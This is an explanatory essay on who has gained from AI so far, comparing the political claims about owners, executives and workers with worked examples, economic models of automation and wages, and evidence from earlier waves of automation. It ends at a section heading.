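# Who has gained from AI so far: shareholders, executives and workers

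## The claim and how the gains from a technology are divided

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a mass product in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text and code on request. Programs that produce text, code or images are called generative AI. Businesses have since spent heavily on generative AI, share prices have risen, and people have argued about who is better off. Shareholders, executives, workers and customers can each gain or lose from a new technology. How the gains are divided among them depends on competition, bargaining over pay and who owns the firms.

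Much of the debate in the United States is between two views. One is that the gains from AI have gone to owners and executives, while lost jobs and weak wages have hurt workers. The other is that rising share prices show the benefit is already broad, because so many Americans keep their retirement savings in shares.

### Four claims in one

The fullest political statement of the first view is *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), which the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee wrote for Senator Bernie Sanders. According to the report, since 1973 labor productivity (output per hour worked) has risen by 150 percent and corporate profits by more than 370 percent, while the average worker's inflation-adjusted weekly wage has fallen by nearly $30. It also gives figures for individual companies, including Amazon, which made $59.2 billion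 in profit in 2024, has laid off 27,000 people since 2022, and paid the former head of its cloud business $34.3 million in a year.

That is really four claims, and any of them could be true while another is false:

1. AI has already produced gains.
2. Owners have received an outsized part of them.
3. Executives have too.
4. Workers have borne the costs.

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) model future scenarios in which four things vary separately: how fast productivity grows, how unequal incomes become, how many workers lose their jobs, and how much of total income goes to capital.

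The committee staff's long-run figures provide little evidence about AI itself, since generative AI was in wide use for only the last three of the fifty-two years they cover. The staff's best-known number, nearly 100 million American jobs lost within a decade, is a forecast made by asking ChatGPT to judge the tasks in federal job descriptions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank friendly to the technology industry, objected in *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025) that the staff had compared total profits with average wages, and that total wages rose 649 percent from 1982 to 2025. The objection is sound, because adding workers raises total wages without necessarily raising the average. But ITIF's figure appears not to be adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices more than tripled over those years, so the real rise would be roughly 125 percent.

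Economists and policymakers disagree about whether AI has produced any gains so far. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, thinks it plainly has. He said that stopping progress in AI “would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy” (quoted in Bove, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*). Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, holds that the country's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Both may be right, because building a data center adds to national output in the year of construction, whether or not the AI inside it ever makes anyone more productive.

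The claims about owners and executives have supporters well beyond Sanders. Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, wrote in *Larry Fink’s 2026 Annual Chairman’s Letter to Investors* (2026) that most wealth in recent decades went to people who owned assets and that AI threatens to repeat the pattern on a larger scale. In an August 2026 report, which Common Dreams covered, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, called high chief-executive pay unfair to “the workers whose labor generates the profit.” In a June 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,533 people in the US workforce, reported in Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 51 percent thought AI at work would only or mostly benefit owners and executives, while 6 percent thought most or all of the benefit would go to workers. These answers record what people expect, not what has happened to them.

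### The reply from share prices

President Trump summarized the opposing view in his State of the Union address of February 2026. According to the official text on govinfo, he said the stock market had set 53 record highs since the election, lifting pensions and retirement accounts for millions of people: “They're all gaining.” His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in Fox News' *Trump predicts major DOW milestone after record-breaking market close* that Wall Street's success is a sign that “Main Street is about to prosper,” because “the stock market lives in the future.”

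A stronger version of the argument goes further than either man did and holds that anyone whose retirement account holds shares already has part of the gain. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price rises as soon as investors expect AI to raise those profits, perhaps years before the company earns them. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by JPMorgan analysts that 30 AI-linked stocks had added more than $5 trillion to American households' wealth in a year. Stocks made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). On this argument, workers will receive the rest of the gain later as employees and customers, since competition, in ITIF's account, makes firms pass on their savings as higher wages or lower prices. Another ITIF writer, Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s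 Share of Income*, rejects the idea that AI will shift income from labor to capital.

Anyone who cites rising share prices in reply accepts that owners have gained and disputes only who those owners are. Bessent's department, the U.S. Treasury, has published remarks acknowledging that 38 percent of households have no exposure to the stock market. The economist Dean Baker makes a different objection, calculating that most people would gain more from reversing the shift from pay to profits than they do from high share prices.

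### The routes a gain can take

A firm's value added is what it earns from its products minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. Leaving taxes aside, all income from production comes out of value added. The labor share is the part that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits, and capital income is the part that goes to owners as profit, interest and rent.

Suppose a firm buys software that lets its staff do more in an hour. For a while it has a surplus, which is income beyond what it needs to keep its capital and workers from leaving. The owners may keep the surplus as profit. Employees may get some of it in higher pay, which economists call rent sharing, most likely where they are hard to replace or can bargain together. The board may award some to the executives. If rivals buy the same software and cut their prices, the firm has to follow, and the surplus goes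 to customers. A higher share price reflects investors' current estimate of future profit, so counting it as a separate gain would count that profit twice.

ITIF argues that lower prices and higher wages eventually absorb all the gains from a technology. Otherwise, it says, profit rates "would be through the roof," whereas profits make up only about 12 percent of national income. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the profit share has grown. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* puts corporate profits at 7.2 percent of gross domestic income, a slightly different base, in 1980 and 11.7 percent in a recent quarter. A rise over forty years suggests that if competition does return all the gains to workers and customers, it does so slowly.

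### From 100 to 110

Suppose a firm has value added of 100 a year, pays 60 in wages and leaves 40 for its owners. AI then raises value added to 110, while the staff, their hours and prices elsewhere stay the same.

| Wages after AI | Owners' income | Labor share | Change in pay | Change in owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 44 | 60.0% | +10% | +10% |
| 63 | 47 | 57.3% | +5% | +17.5% |
| 60 | 50 | 54.5% | none | +25% |

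Suppose a technology raises total income from 100 to 110, and wages were 60 before. If wages rise to 66, workers keep their share, and if wages stay at 60, owners take the whole gain. A rise to 63 is harder to judge. Every worker is better paid than before, but labor's share has fallen because workers got only 3 of the extra 10.

Someone who judges by pay will not think 63 is unfair. Axios acknowledges that the economy may have grown so much that workers are better off with a smaller share of it. Real median household income was 39 percent higher in 2024 than in 1984. Someone who judges by share will think 63 is unfair, and not necessarily out of envy. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that income moving from labor to capital feeds the political and financial dominance of a very small, very rich class. A 5 percent raise does not remove that concern. The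 AFL-CIO's standard, that reward should follow contribution, does not produce a number here, because the owners paid for the software, the workers made it useful, and there would be no extra 10 to divide without both.

Whether gains are "outsized" depends on the standard used to judge them. The pay standard is the natural one for asking whether workers have borne costs, and the share standard for asking whether owners have done unusually well. In much of the public debate, one side cites pay and the other cites shares.

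The wage bill can also hide a worker's loss. Say the original 60 went to ten workers at 6 each. If the firm lets one go and pays the other nine 7 each, the wage bill is 63, as in the middle row, and average pay has risen by almost 17 percent, but one worker has lost all their pay from the firm. Lower prices can hide a gain to customers. If competition cuts the firm's prices until its value added is back at 100, with wages of 60 and profit of 40, its accounts show no change, although customers get a tenth more for the same money.

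Executives are a larger complication, because the official statistics treat them as labor. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, counts corporate officers' compensation as wages and salaries, along with employees' gains from the most common kind of stock option (BEA glossary, *Wages and salaries*). An option is a right to buy shares at a price fixed in advance. When an executive uses one, the difference between the market price and the fixed price counts as wages on the tax return (BEA 2008). An executive who buys 100,000 shares at $20 when they trade at $120 adds $10 million to the nation's wages, though the money came from a rise in the share price.

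In the example, suppose executives received 10 of the original 60 in wages and everyone else received 50. After AI, the wage bill is 66, with 15 going to executives and 51 to everyone else. Labor's share of value added stays at 60 percent, but executive pay has risen by half and ordinary pay by 2 percent, and ordinary workers' share of value added has fallen from 50 percent to about 46. A stable labor share is therefore no evidence against the claim about executives, and a falling one may understate what other employees have lost.

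### Income and wealth

Income is what a person receives over a period, such as a year's wages or dividends, while wealth is what a person owns at a given moment. Wages count as income and the value of shares counts as wealth, so the two are awkward to compare.

In the earlier example where the firm's owners take the whole gain, their income rises from 40 to 50 a year. If investors pay twenty times yearly profit for such firms, the firm's market value rises from 800 to 1,000. The owners become 200 richer on the day investors are convinced that profit will rise, possibly before the software has earned anything. Adding the 200 to the extra 10 a year would be double counting, because the 200 is the price investors put on that extra income. The owners can also lose the 200 if investors change their minds. In late November 2026 the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, was about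 8 percent below its October 6 record (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts*).

No market puts a price on a worker's future raises. If AI were going to lift wages every year from 2030 onward, nothing would show up in workers' accounts today. So early in a technology's life, the figures will tend to show owners ahead even if the gains are eventually split evenly. Fink's most striking statistic should be read carefully for the same reason. Since 1989, he wrote, a dollar in the US stock market has grown to more than 15 times the value of a dollar tied to median wages. This compares the growth of money left invested for decades with the growth of a paycheck that people receive, and mostly spend, every month. It shows that owning shares was profitable, but not how much income each group took home.

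### Wider or narrower gaps

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, set out both possibilities in a speech on July 14, 2026. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) begins with the existing gaps in income and wealth. The top fifth of American households earned 52 percent of all income in 2024. Wealth is even more unequal, with the top tenth holding 59 percent and the bottom half less than 3 percent.

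AI could widen these gaps, Barr said, by reducing demand for workers, including young graduates whose skills AI can copy more easily than earlier technologies could. Unequal use might widen them further. In a Federal Reserve survey, 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school education or less. Barr would not predict which group would benefit, because if AI mostly replaces people, the workers it does not affect will be better off. He was also concerned that a few firms could pull ahead, because more data and computing power make better models, which speed up the development of the next ones. The returns could then go mainly to those firms' owners.

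Barr counted AI that works as a tutor and assistant among the hopeful possibilities. He cited an experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which professionals who used AI for writing tasks took 40 percent less time and produced work of 18 percent higher quality. Those who had done worst without help improved most. He said new kinds of jobs might appear, and people with a good idea but no training in finance or coding might find it easier to start a business. He thought education and competition would strongly influence the outcome, though competition alone would not guarantee less inequality. He made no prediction. As of July, he saw little evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy, but some evidence that it had made it harder for young people to enter certain jobs.

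Barr presented these as alternative futures, but parts of both could happen together. The gaps between workers, which the experiment concerns, could narrow even as concentration widens the gap between workers and owners. The Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh (2026) makes this argument in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*. He notes that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 15 percent overall and by around 30 percent for the less experienced, but that society could still become more unequal as automation raises the return to wealth.

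### Compared with what?

The example assumed that AI caused the whole rise in value added from 100 to 110, but real firms change for many reasons at once. Suppose that without AI this firm would have reached 104 and paid 62.4 in wages. Since it reached 110 and paid 63, AI added 6 to value added and 0.6 to wages. Workers therefore got a tenth of the gain from AI, rather than the three tenths found by comparing the firm before and after. Or suppose foreign competition would have pushed value added down to 98 and wages to 57 without AI. Then AI added 12 to value added, and workers got half of it. The firm's accounts are identical in both cases, which differ only in what would have happened without AI, and nobody can observe that.

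Actual figures have the same problem, because they also reflect causes other than AI. Non-financial corporate profits in the United States jumped by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Michael Gapen, an economist at the bank Morgan Stanley, attributed the jump to firms raising prices while their costs barely moved, not to productivity gains from AI, as Fortune (2026) reported. Labor's share of income had been falling for decades before ChatGPT. For workers, Bank of America analysts listed higher prices from tariffs among the troubles of the previous year, according to another Fortune (2026) report.

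Researchers partly get around this by comparing people or firms with high AI exposure to similar ones with low exposure. Exposure is an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. The method fails where AI affects the comparison group too. Krugman describes one way this could happen: spending on data centers, which employ very few people, crowds out investment in housing and manufacturing, and so lowers the demand for labor “relative to what it would have been.” A builder who loses work that way has low exposure to AI, so a researcher would count them as unaffected.

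## What economic models predict about wages and profits

Economists also study a new technology by adding it to a model of a simplified economy, which specifies who produces what and who earns what from it, and working out what happens to wages and profits. Such models are useful because automation, higher returns on capital and market power can all cut labor's share of income, but should affect wages, investment and prices differently. The models' predictions are not evidence of what AI has done so far.

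### The task model

Economists usually start from the work of Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale. Their 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, treats production as a set of tasks. To settle a claim, for instance, an insurer has to read the form, check the policy, estimate the damage and talk to the customer. Machines, which here include software, do some tasks and people do the others, because the firm gives each task to whichever does it more cheaply.

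Call the fraction of tasks that machines do I. In the simplest version of the model, firms spend the same amount on every task, and competition leaves owners with no more than the normal return on their machines. People do a fraction 1 − I of the tasks, so they receive that fraction of the income, and the labor share is 1 − I. If Y is output and L is the number of workers, then:

wage = (1 − I) × Y / L

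Automation raises I, which affects the wage in two ways. The displacement effect is the fall in 1 − I as machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect is the rise in output, Y, because machines do those tasks more cheaply. As output rises, firms need more of the work that people still do. Wages rise if the productivity effect is larger and fall if it is smaller.

Suppose I rises from 0.40 to 0.45, so that labor's share falls from 60 to 55 percent. Output then has to rise by 9.1 percent (60/55 ≈ 1.091) to keep wages from falling. If it rises by only 5 percent, wages fall by almost 4 percent, while the income of the machines' owners rises by 18 percent.

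How hard it is to raise productivity by 9.1 percent depends on how much cheaper machines are than people. The gain is roughly the share of tasks that machines take over times the saving on each. If machines take over 5 percent of tasks at a saving of 30 percent, productivity rises by about 1.5 percent, and wages fall by about 7 percent unless firms also add machines. To reach 9.1 percent this way, machines would have to do the newly automated tasks for less than a fifth of what people cost. Wages therefore suffer most when machines are just cheap enough to replace people but save too little to raise productivity much. Economists call this "so-so" automation.

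In the model's third element, firms also create new tasks that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises both the labor share and the demand for labor. If new tasks bring I back from 0.45 to 0.43, a 5 percent rise in output is enough to return wages almost to their starting level. Without new tasks, automation can only lower labor's share. In the simulations in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), labor's income collapses once machines do every task.

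Economists can use industry accounts to test whether displacement or new tasks dominate. In the industries that adopt AI, the wage bill should grow more slowly than value added if displacement dominates, and faster if new tasks do. Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data this way to study the decades before generative AI, and concluded that displacement had sped up while the reinstatement of labor through new tasks had weakened.

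### How wages can rise while labor's share falls

Wages can rise even as labor's share of output falls, if output grows enough. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) assume a competitive economy in which doubling both capital and labor doubles output. They prove that the labor share that gives the highest wage then depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If labor's actual share is above this wage-maximizing level, more automation raises wages even as it lowers labor's share.

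In a simple model, output per worker equals capital per worker, k, raised to the power of capital's share of income. If k is 10, cutting labor's share from 60 to 50 percent raises output per worker from 2.51 to 3.16 and the wage from 1.51 to 1.58. If k is 3, the same cut lowers the wage from 0.93 to 0.87. Giving machines more tasks raises output more when machines are plentiful, and only in the first case is the increase large enough to make up for labor's smaller share.

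Autor and Kausik apply a more general formula to the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, and estimate that in all twelve, labor's share of income is above the level that would maximize wages. They calculate that the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019.

The logic is sound, but the 16 percent estimate looks fragile, so the mechanism deserves more weight than the figure. The formula for the wage effect contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which depends on the units of measurement. In the simple case above, a k of 10 and a k of 0.01 could describe the same machines, valued in dollars or in thousands of dollars, yet they imply opposite effects on wages.

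Much also depends on how easily firms can replace labor with capital. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of capital to labor rises when labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) calls it the key parameter in determining whether the displacement effect or the productivity effect is larger. The table assumes that labor initially gets 60 percent of income and that capital per worker then doubles while nothing else changes.

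| Elasticity of substitution | Output per worker | Wages | Labor share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +25% | +56% | 75% |
| 1 | +32% | +32% | 60% |
| 1.5 | +35% | +22% | 54% |
| Unlimited | +40% | none | 43% |

Extra capital lowers labor's share of income if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, and raises it if the elasticity is below 1. Even when it is above 1, wages still rise unless machines are perfect substitutes for people. Many studies put the elasticity between 0.5 and 1.5, and Autor and Kausik estimate 0.92 for the United States. If that estimate is right, the accumulation of machines alone cannot explain a falling American labor share, and there must be another cause, such as machines taking over new tasks or firms gaining market power.

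These estimates are based on past machines, and AI may be a closer substitute for people. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) treats AI as a separate kind of capital. In its model, wages rise while income shifts toward capital as long as AI and labor complement each other, but wages fall if AI can replace workers perfectly. The table shows no change in wages under perfect replacement because the model behind it has only one kind of capital. When there are also buildings and equipment in limited supply, adding AI that perfectly replaces workers is like adding workers who have to share them, which lowers wages.

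Wages also depend on how easily one task can substitute for another. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as firms gather data. In its model, wages stagnate when tasks are poor substitutes, because displacement eventually cancels the productivity effect exactly. If tasks are good substitutes, automation can stop before it reaches every task, and wages keep growing.

Researchers need to look at the labor share, investment and pay together to test the optimistic reading. A falling labor share would fit that reading if capital per worker and real wages were also rising. If wages were flat and investment weak, a falling share would suggest market power instead. Autor and Kausik exclude that case because they expect a falling share to lower wages directly when firms use market power to take more of the income.

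### Jobs that pay above the market rate

Some jobs pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere, because of a union contract, a license requirement or an employer who pays extra to keep staff motivated. Economists call the extra pay a rent. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) shows that firms have the strongest reason to automate these jobs.

Suppose an insurance adjuster earns $27 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, and software can do the work for $25. The firm buys the software and saves $2 an hour. The adjuster moves to a $20 job and loses $7. The net loss of $5 is waste, because $25 is spent on software to free up labor worth $20. If the job had paid $20, the firm would have kept the adjuster.

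In the wage formula, lost rents reduce a group's pay on top of the displacement effect. This loss equals the share of the group's work that machines take over, times the extra that those jobs paid. If software takes over a tenth of a group's work, and those jobs paid 35 percent above the group's average, the group's average pay falls by a further 3.5 percent. The exposed group bears all of this loss, whereas the displacement effect partly spreads to other workers, because displaced workers compete for their jobs and push down pay there.

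Even if owners have gained at workers' expense, their gain therefore need not equal the workers' loss. The adjuster lost $7 and the owners gained $2, so anyone who looked only at profits would underestimate the loss to workers.

The theory also predicts that automation affects pay unevenly within an exposed group, such as people of the same age and education. The lowest-paid members have no rents to lose, so their pay moves only with the group's basic wage. Those further up lose the most, though losses can shrink again at the very top if machines cannot do some of the best-paid jobs. A graph of pay changes from the lowest-paid to the highest-paid is then U-shaped. Acemoglu and Restrepo found this shape in American data for 1980 to 2016, and estimated that lost rents had offset 60 to 90 percent of automation's productivity gains.

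Testing this for AI would require payroll records that follow people from one job to the next. If people who lose work to AI soon find jobs at similar pay, they had few rents to lose. The waste also depends on rigid pay. If an adjuster could keep the job by accepting $24, the adjuster would lose $3 and the firm would have no reason to buy the software.

### Higher returns to wealth

Automation requires machines, which are paid for with savings. In textbook models, savers eventually supply all the capital firms want at the same return as before, so every productivity gain ends up in wages. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, fortunes do not last because people die, heirs spend the money and businesses fail. Savers therefore supply more capital only if the return is permanently higher, so owners of capital keep part of the gain.

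A productivity gain has to go to workers or to owners, so in percentage terms it equals labor's share of income times the rise in wages, plus capital's share times the rise in what each unit of capital earns. In the earlier example, where machines take over 5 percent of tasks at a saving of 30 percent, productivity rises by 1.5 percent. If the earnings of each unit of capital return to their old level, wages rise by about 2.5 percent. If those earnings rise by 3.75 percent, wages do not change. If firms add no machines, each machine earns about 14 percent more and wages fall by 7 percent, as described earlier.

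Moll and his co-authors work through a larger example, based on American automation since 1980. Machines again cut the cost of each task they take over by 30 percent. In the long run, output grows by 11 percent, the return on wealth rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent a year, and average wages fall by 1 percent. Wealth also becomes more concentrated, because wealthy people's fortunes grow faster.

Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth as a whole has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980. Interest rates on government bonds fell over the same period, but this does not necessarily refute the theory, because rich households own mostly businesses and shares. For AI, the best measure is the yearly income that businesses earn per dollar of capital, including data centers. If it rises and stays high even after years of heavy investment, owners are keeping a lasting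 part of the gain. If the investment drives it back down, wages should benefit. Rising share prices cannot show which is happening, since an investor who pays more for the same profits earns a lower return.

### Market power

In the models so far, owners earn only the going return on their capital. A firm without close rivals can also charge more than it costs to make one more unit, a gap called a markup. Suppose machines still do 40 percent of tasks, and firms start charging 10 percent more than cost. Out of every $110 of income, $60 goes to workers, $40 to the owners of the machines and $10 to the firms' owners as pure profit. Labor's share drops to 54.5 percent, almost the same as when automation cut it to 55. But here machines have taken over no new tasks, output has not grown, and wages buy 9 percent less because prices are higher.

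Automation and rising markups can both lower the labor share, so distinguishing them requires other data. Automation should bring investment and falling costs, whereas rising markups raise prices relative to costs and make profits grow faster than the capital used to earn them.

The companies that supply AI may be especially likely to gain market power. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) points to economies of scale and scope, which favor a few big suppliers. Developing a leading model is enormously expensive, but the supplier can spread the cost over more and more customers, and one model can serve many industries. The paper warns that the market could tip toward a single leader, and that big technology companies could extend their control by investing in AI developers.

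AI companies were competing fiercely in September 2024. Fourteen had models better than the original GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the year before. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than 18 months, and Meta was giving its models away. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This is close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

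Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia, by contrast, held 98 percent of the market for data-center GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI models. One part of the AI industry can therefore make large profits while another makes almost none, so a test for market power has to look at each part separately. If model developers stopped cutting prices for the same quality while their running costs kept falling, that would be evidence of market power. New entrants and continued price cuts would be evidence against it.

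### Gains for the people who build AI

Some workers may do better than owners. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, group workers by their relation to AI instead of by skill. The first group, which includes machine-learning engineers and system architects, builds AI. The second, which includes doctors and teachers, neither builds AI nor loses work to it. The third, which includes translators, customer-service agents and routine coders, does things that AI can also do.

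Employers can choose between a translator and an AI system, so a translator's wage cannot stay above the price of AI that does the same work. As AI improves, its price falls and the translator's wage falls with it, even though the economy is growing. Doctors' and teachers' pay grows in line with GDP, while engineers' pay grows faster because AI companies compete with other employers to hire them. If engineers and replaceable workers contribute equally to making AI, doubling AI's productivity quadruples the ratio of engineers' wages to replaceable workers' wages. Retraining translators as engineers helps those who switch but leaves the ratio unchanged, because more engineers make AI cheaper, which lowers the pay of the remaining translators.

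The model is less informative about shareholders because labor is the only input in its competitive version, so all income is wages and owners get nothing by assumption. Jackson and Kanik acknowledge that where AI also needs scarce chips, energy or land, their owners would take part of the gain. The model does show that AI could widen the gaps between workers even if capital took nothing.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, the owners of AI earn a profit when a monopolist supplies it. The monopolist charges more and sells less than competing suppliers would, so adoption is slower, translators' pay falls less, engineers' pay rises less and total output is smaller. When adoption has just begun, the monopolist's profit is smaller than the replaceable workers' losses. In one simulation, profit exceeded those losses only once AI was almost six times as productive as when adoption began. Workers may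 therefore have lost income even if AI companies' profits are small.

Data on pay by occupation can test many of these predictions, including that engineers' pay will grow faster than GDP and that real pay for replaceable work will fall. If translators' wages held up while the price of machine translation collapsed, the assumption that AI is a perfect substitute for translators would be wrong.

### The case for labor

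The same models give more hopeful predictions under different assumptions. One is that AI helps people with their tasks instead of taking the tasks over. If an AI assistant made every worker 15 percent more productive at their existing tasks, output and wages in the simple task model would both rise by almost 9 percent, and labor's share would stay at 60 percent. The customer-support agents in Leigh's example became about 15 percent more productive, and novices gained the most.

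For a single occupation, the outcome is less certain. If customers do not call more often, an employer whose call-center agents become 15 percent more productive needs 13 percent fewer of them. Experienced agents may also lose their pay premium once novices using AI can match them. Productivity experiments therefore cannot settle who gains. That requires hiring and pay records, separated for novices and veterans, from jobs where people use the tools.

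Most of these models assume that competition passes the gains on to customers, which is also the argument ITIF relies on. If this is happening with AI, the profit margins of early adopters should rise and later fall back, while prices for services that use a lot of AI should fall relative to other prices. If margins stay high long after every rival has the same software, that would be evidence against the argument. Even perfect competition among the firms that use AI does not help customers, though, if the savings go to an AI or chip supplier that has no competitors.

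The creation of new tasks is the only one of these forces that raises labor's share in the simple task model, and it is the hardest to foresee. This reinstatement effect requires people to be better than machines at the new tasks, and there may be fewer such tasks as AI becomes more general. Researchers could look for kinds of work that did not exist before 2022 and check whether they employ enough people, at high enough pay, to make the wage bill grow faster than value added.

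## What happened to pay and profits in earlier waves of automation

Steam power, industrial robots and computers have been in use long enough for economists to study who gained from them. The evidence is much better for recent decades. Historians of early industrial Britain have to estimate national income from scattered records, while economists studying the Netherlands since 2000 can follow individual workers from year to year.

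### The British wage lag

The British Industrial Revolution is the best-known case in which new technology seems to have enriched owners first. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the Oxford economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123 percent against 90 percent. Allen named the lag after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as it was ending.

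Profits rose during the lag. By Allen's estimates, the yearly return on capital rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Labor's share of national income fell from about 60 percent to about 50 percent, while capital's share grew from 20 percent to over 40 percent.

Allen's explanation is that the new technology needed a lot of capital, and capital was scarce because savings came out of profits and rents. In his account, owners of capital earned high returns and reinvested them, and by mid-century that reinvestment had built up enough capital for wages to grow along with productivity.

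Allen calculates profits by subtracting wages and rents from national income, so if his estimate of wages is too low, his estimate of profits is too high by the same amount. This is a weakness because historians disagree widely about wages. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) compares four estimates of real wage growth between 1780 and 1840. Charles Feinstein's index, the source of the 12 percent, is the lowest. Allen's cost-of-living figures raise it to 18 percent, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf get 35 percent, and Gregory Clark gets 46.5 percent. Crafts also lowers the estimated growth of output per worker from 46 percent to about 38. Real wages therefore grew faster than output per worker on Clark's figures, and almost as fast on Humphries and Weisdorf's.

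Part of the disagreement is about how many days a year people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf argue in *Unreal wages?* (2019) that estimates based on daily wages understate yearly incomes during industrialization. They attribute growth to an "industrious revolution". But if people earned more partly because they worked more days, they gave up leisure for some of the gain.

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two optimistic wage series. Labor's share depends on wages relative to the price of what workers make, so he adjusts Allen's money wages for those prices rather than for the cost of living. If a mill worker's pay and cost of living both rise by 10 percent while the price of cloth stays the same, the worker is no better off, but the mill owner is paying 10 percent more for labor relative to the price of cloth. In Britain, the prices of exports such as cotton cloth were falling fast.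 By Crafts's calculation, labor's share rose from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44.4 percent. Capital's share still grew, from 17.2 percent in 1770 to 31.3 percent in 1860, but at the expense of landowners.

Crafts concludes that the period is a poor model for current fears about AI. Productivity grew by less than 0.4 percent a year before 1830, so there were few gains to share, and the population was growing at a rate that would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. He is persuasive on the labor share because he uses the right prices. The lag in living standards is harder to dismiss, because his own figures also show output per worker rising 1.6 times as much as real earnings between 1770 and 1840. Workers probably did wait a long time for their gains, but it is doubtful that capitalists received the difference.

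### Robots in American towns

An industrial robot is a machine that can be programmed to do several kinds of manual work, such as welding, painting and packing, without an operator. To measure how robots affected local jobs and pay, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots from which industries employed people there before robots spread and how quickly those industries then adopted them. For example, a town that made cars was highly exposed.

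American firms might buy robots because their industry is already in trouble, and the resulting losses could then be wrongly attributed to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to isolate the adoption driven by better technology. They also checked that the exposed zones had not been following a different trend between 1970 and 1990.

From 1993 to 2007, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that an increase of this size cut the share of people with jobs in a commuting zone by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with a zone with no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Many of these jobs were in construction, shops and personal services, which lost customers when factory workers lost income.

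The national effect should be smaller, because people elsewhere can buy cheaper goods and may own part of the firms that use robots. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, which includes these benefits, employment falls by 0.2 percentage points (3.3 jobs per robot), wages fall by 0.42 percent, and income from capital rises by 1.87 percent.

Critics say AI is now producing that combination. But Acemoglu and Restrepo measured only jobs and wages. They calculated the gain to capital with a model, which assumes that robots cut costs by about 30 percent and that each robot does the work of three people. They advise more caution about the national figures than about the local ones.

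The wage losses were concentrated in roughly the bottom third of the pay distribution, but among people without a college degree they extended almost to the top. No education group gained, not even people with a master's degree or doctorate, which surprised Acemoglu and Restrepo.

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels had reached a partly different result in 2018 by comparing industries across countries. They found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since an industry's average wage can rise simply because its lowest-paid workers have left.

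### Firms that automate and their rivals

Studies of individual firms seem at first to contradict the American results. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Koch, Manuylov and Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised output by 20 to 25 percent within four years and increased employment by about 10 percent, while labor's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Firms that did not adopt robots lost jobs.

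*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found the same pattern in France. Only 598 of 55,390 firms adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. They grew and hired at the expense of their competitors, and robot adoption was associated with lower employment overall.

Growing firms may also be the ones that choose to automate. In *Firm-Level Automation* (2020), James Bessen, Maarten Goos and colleagues report that Dutch firms that automate grow faster than others in both jobs and revenue, but that their job growth slows markedly around the time they automate. Their faster growth is therefore weak evidence that automation creates jobs. Studies that find hiring at firms using a new technology also show little about workers as a whole unless they count jobs at rival firms.

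### What workers lost when their employer automated

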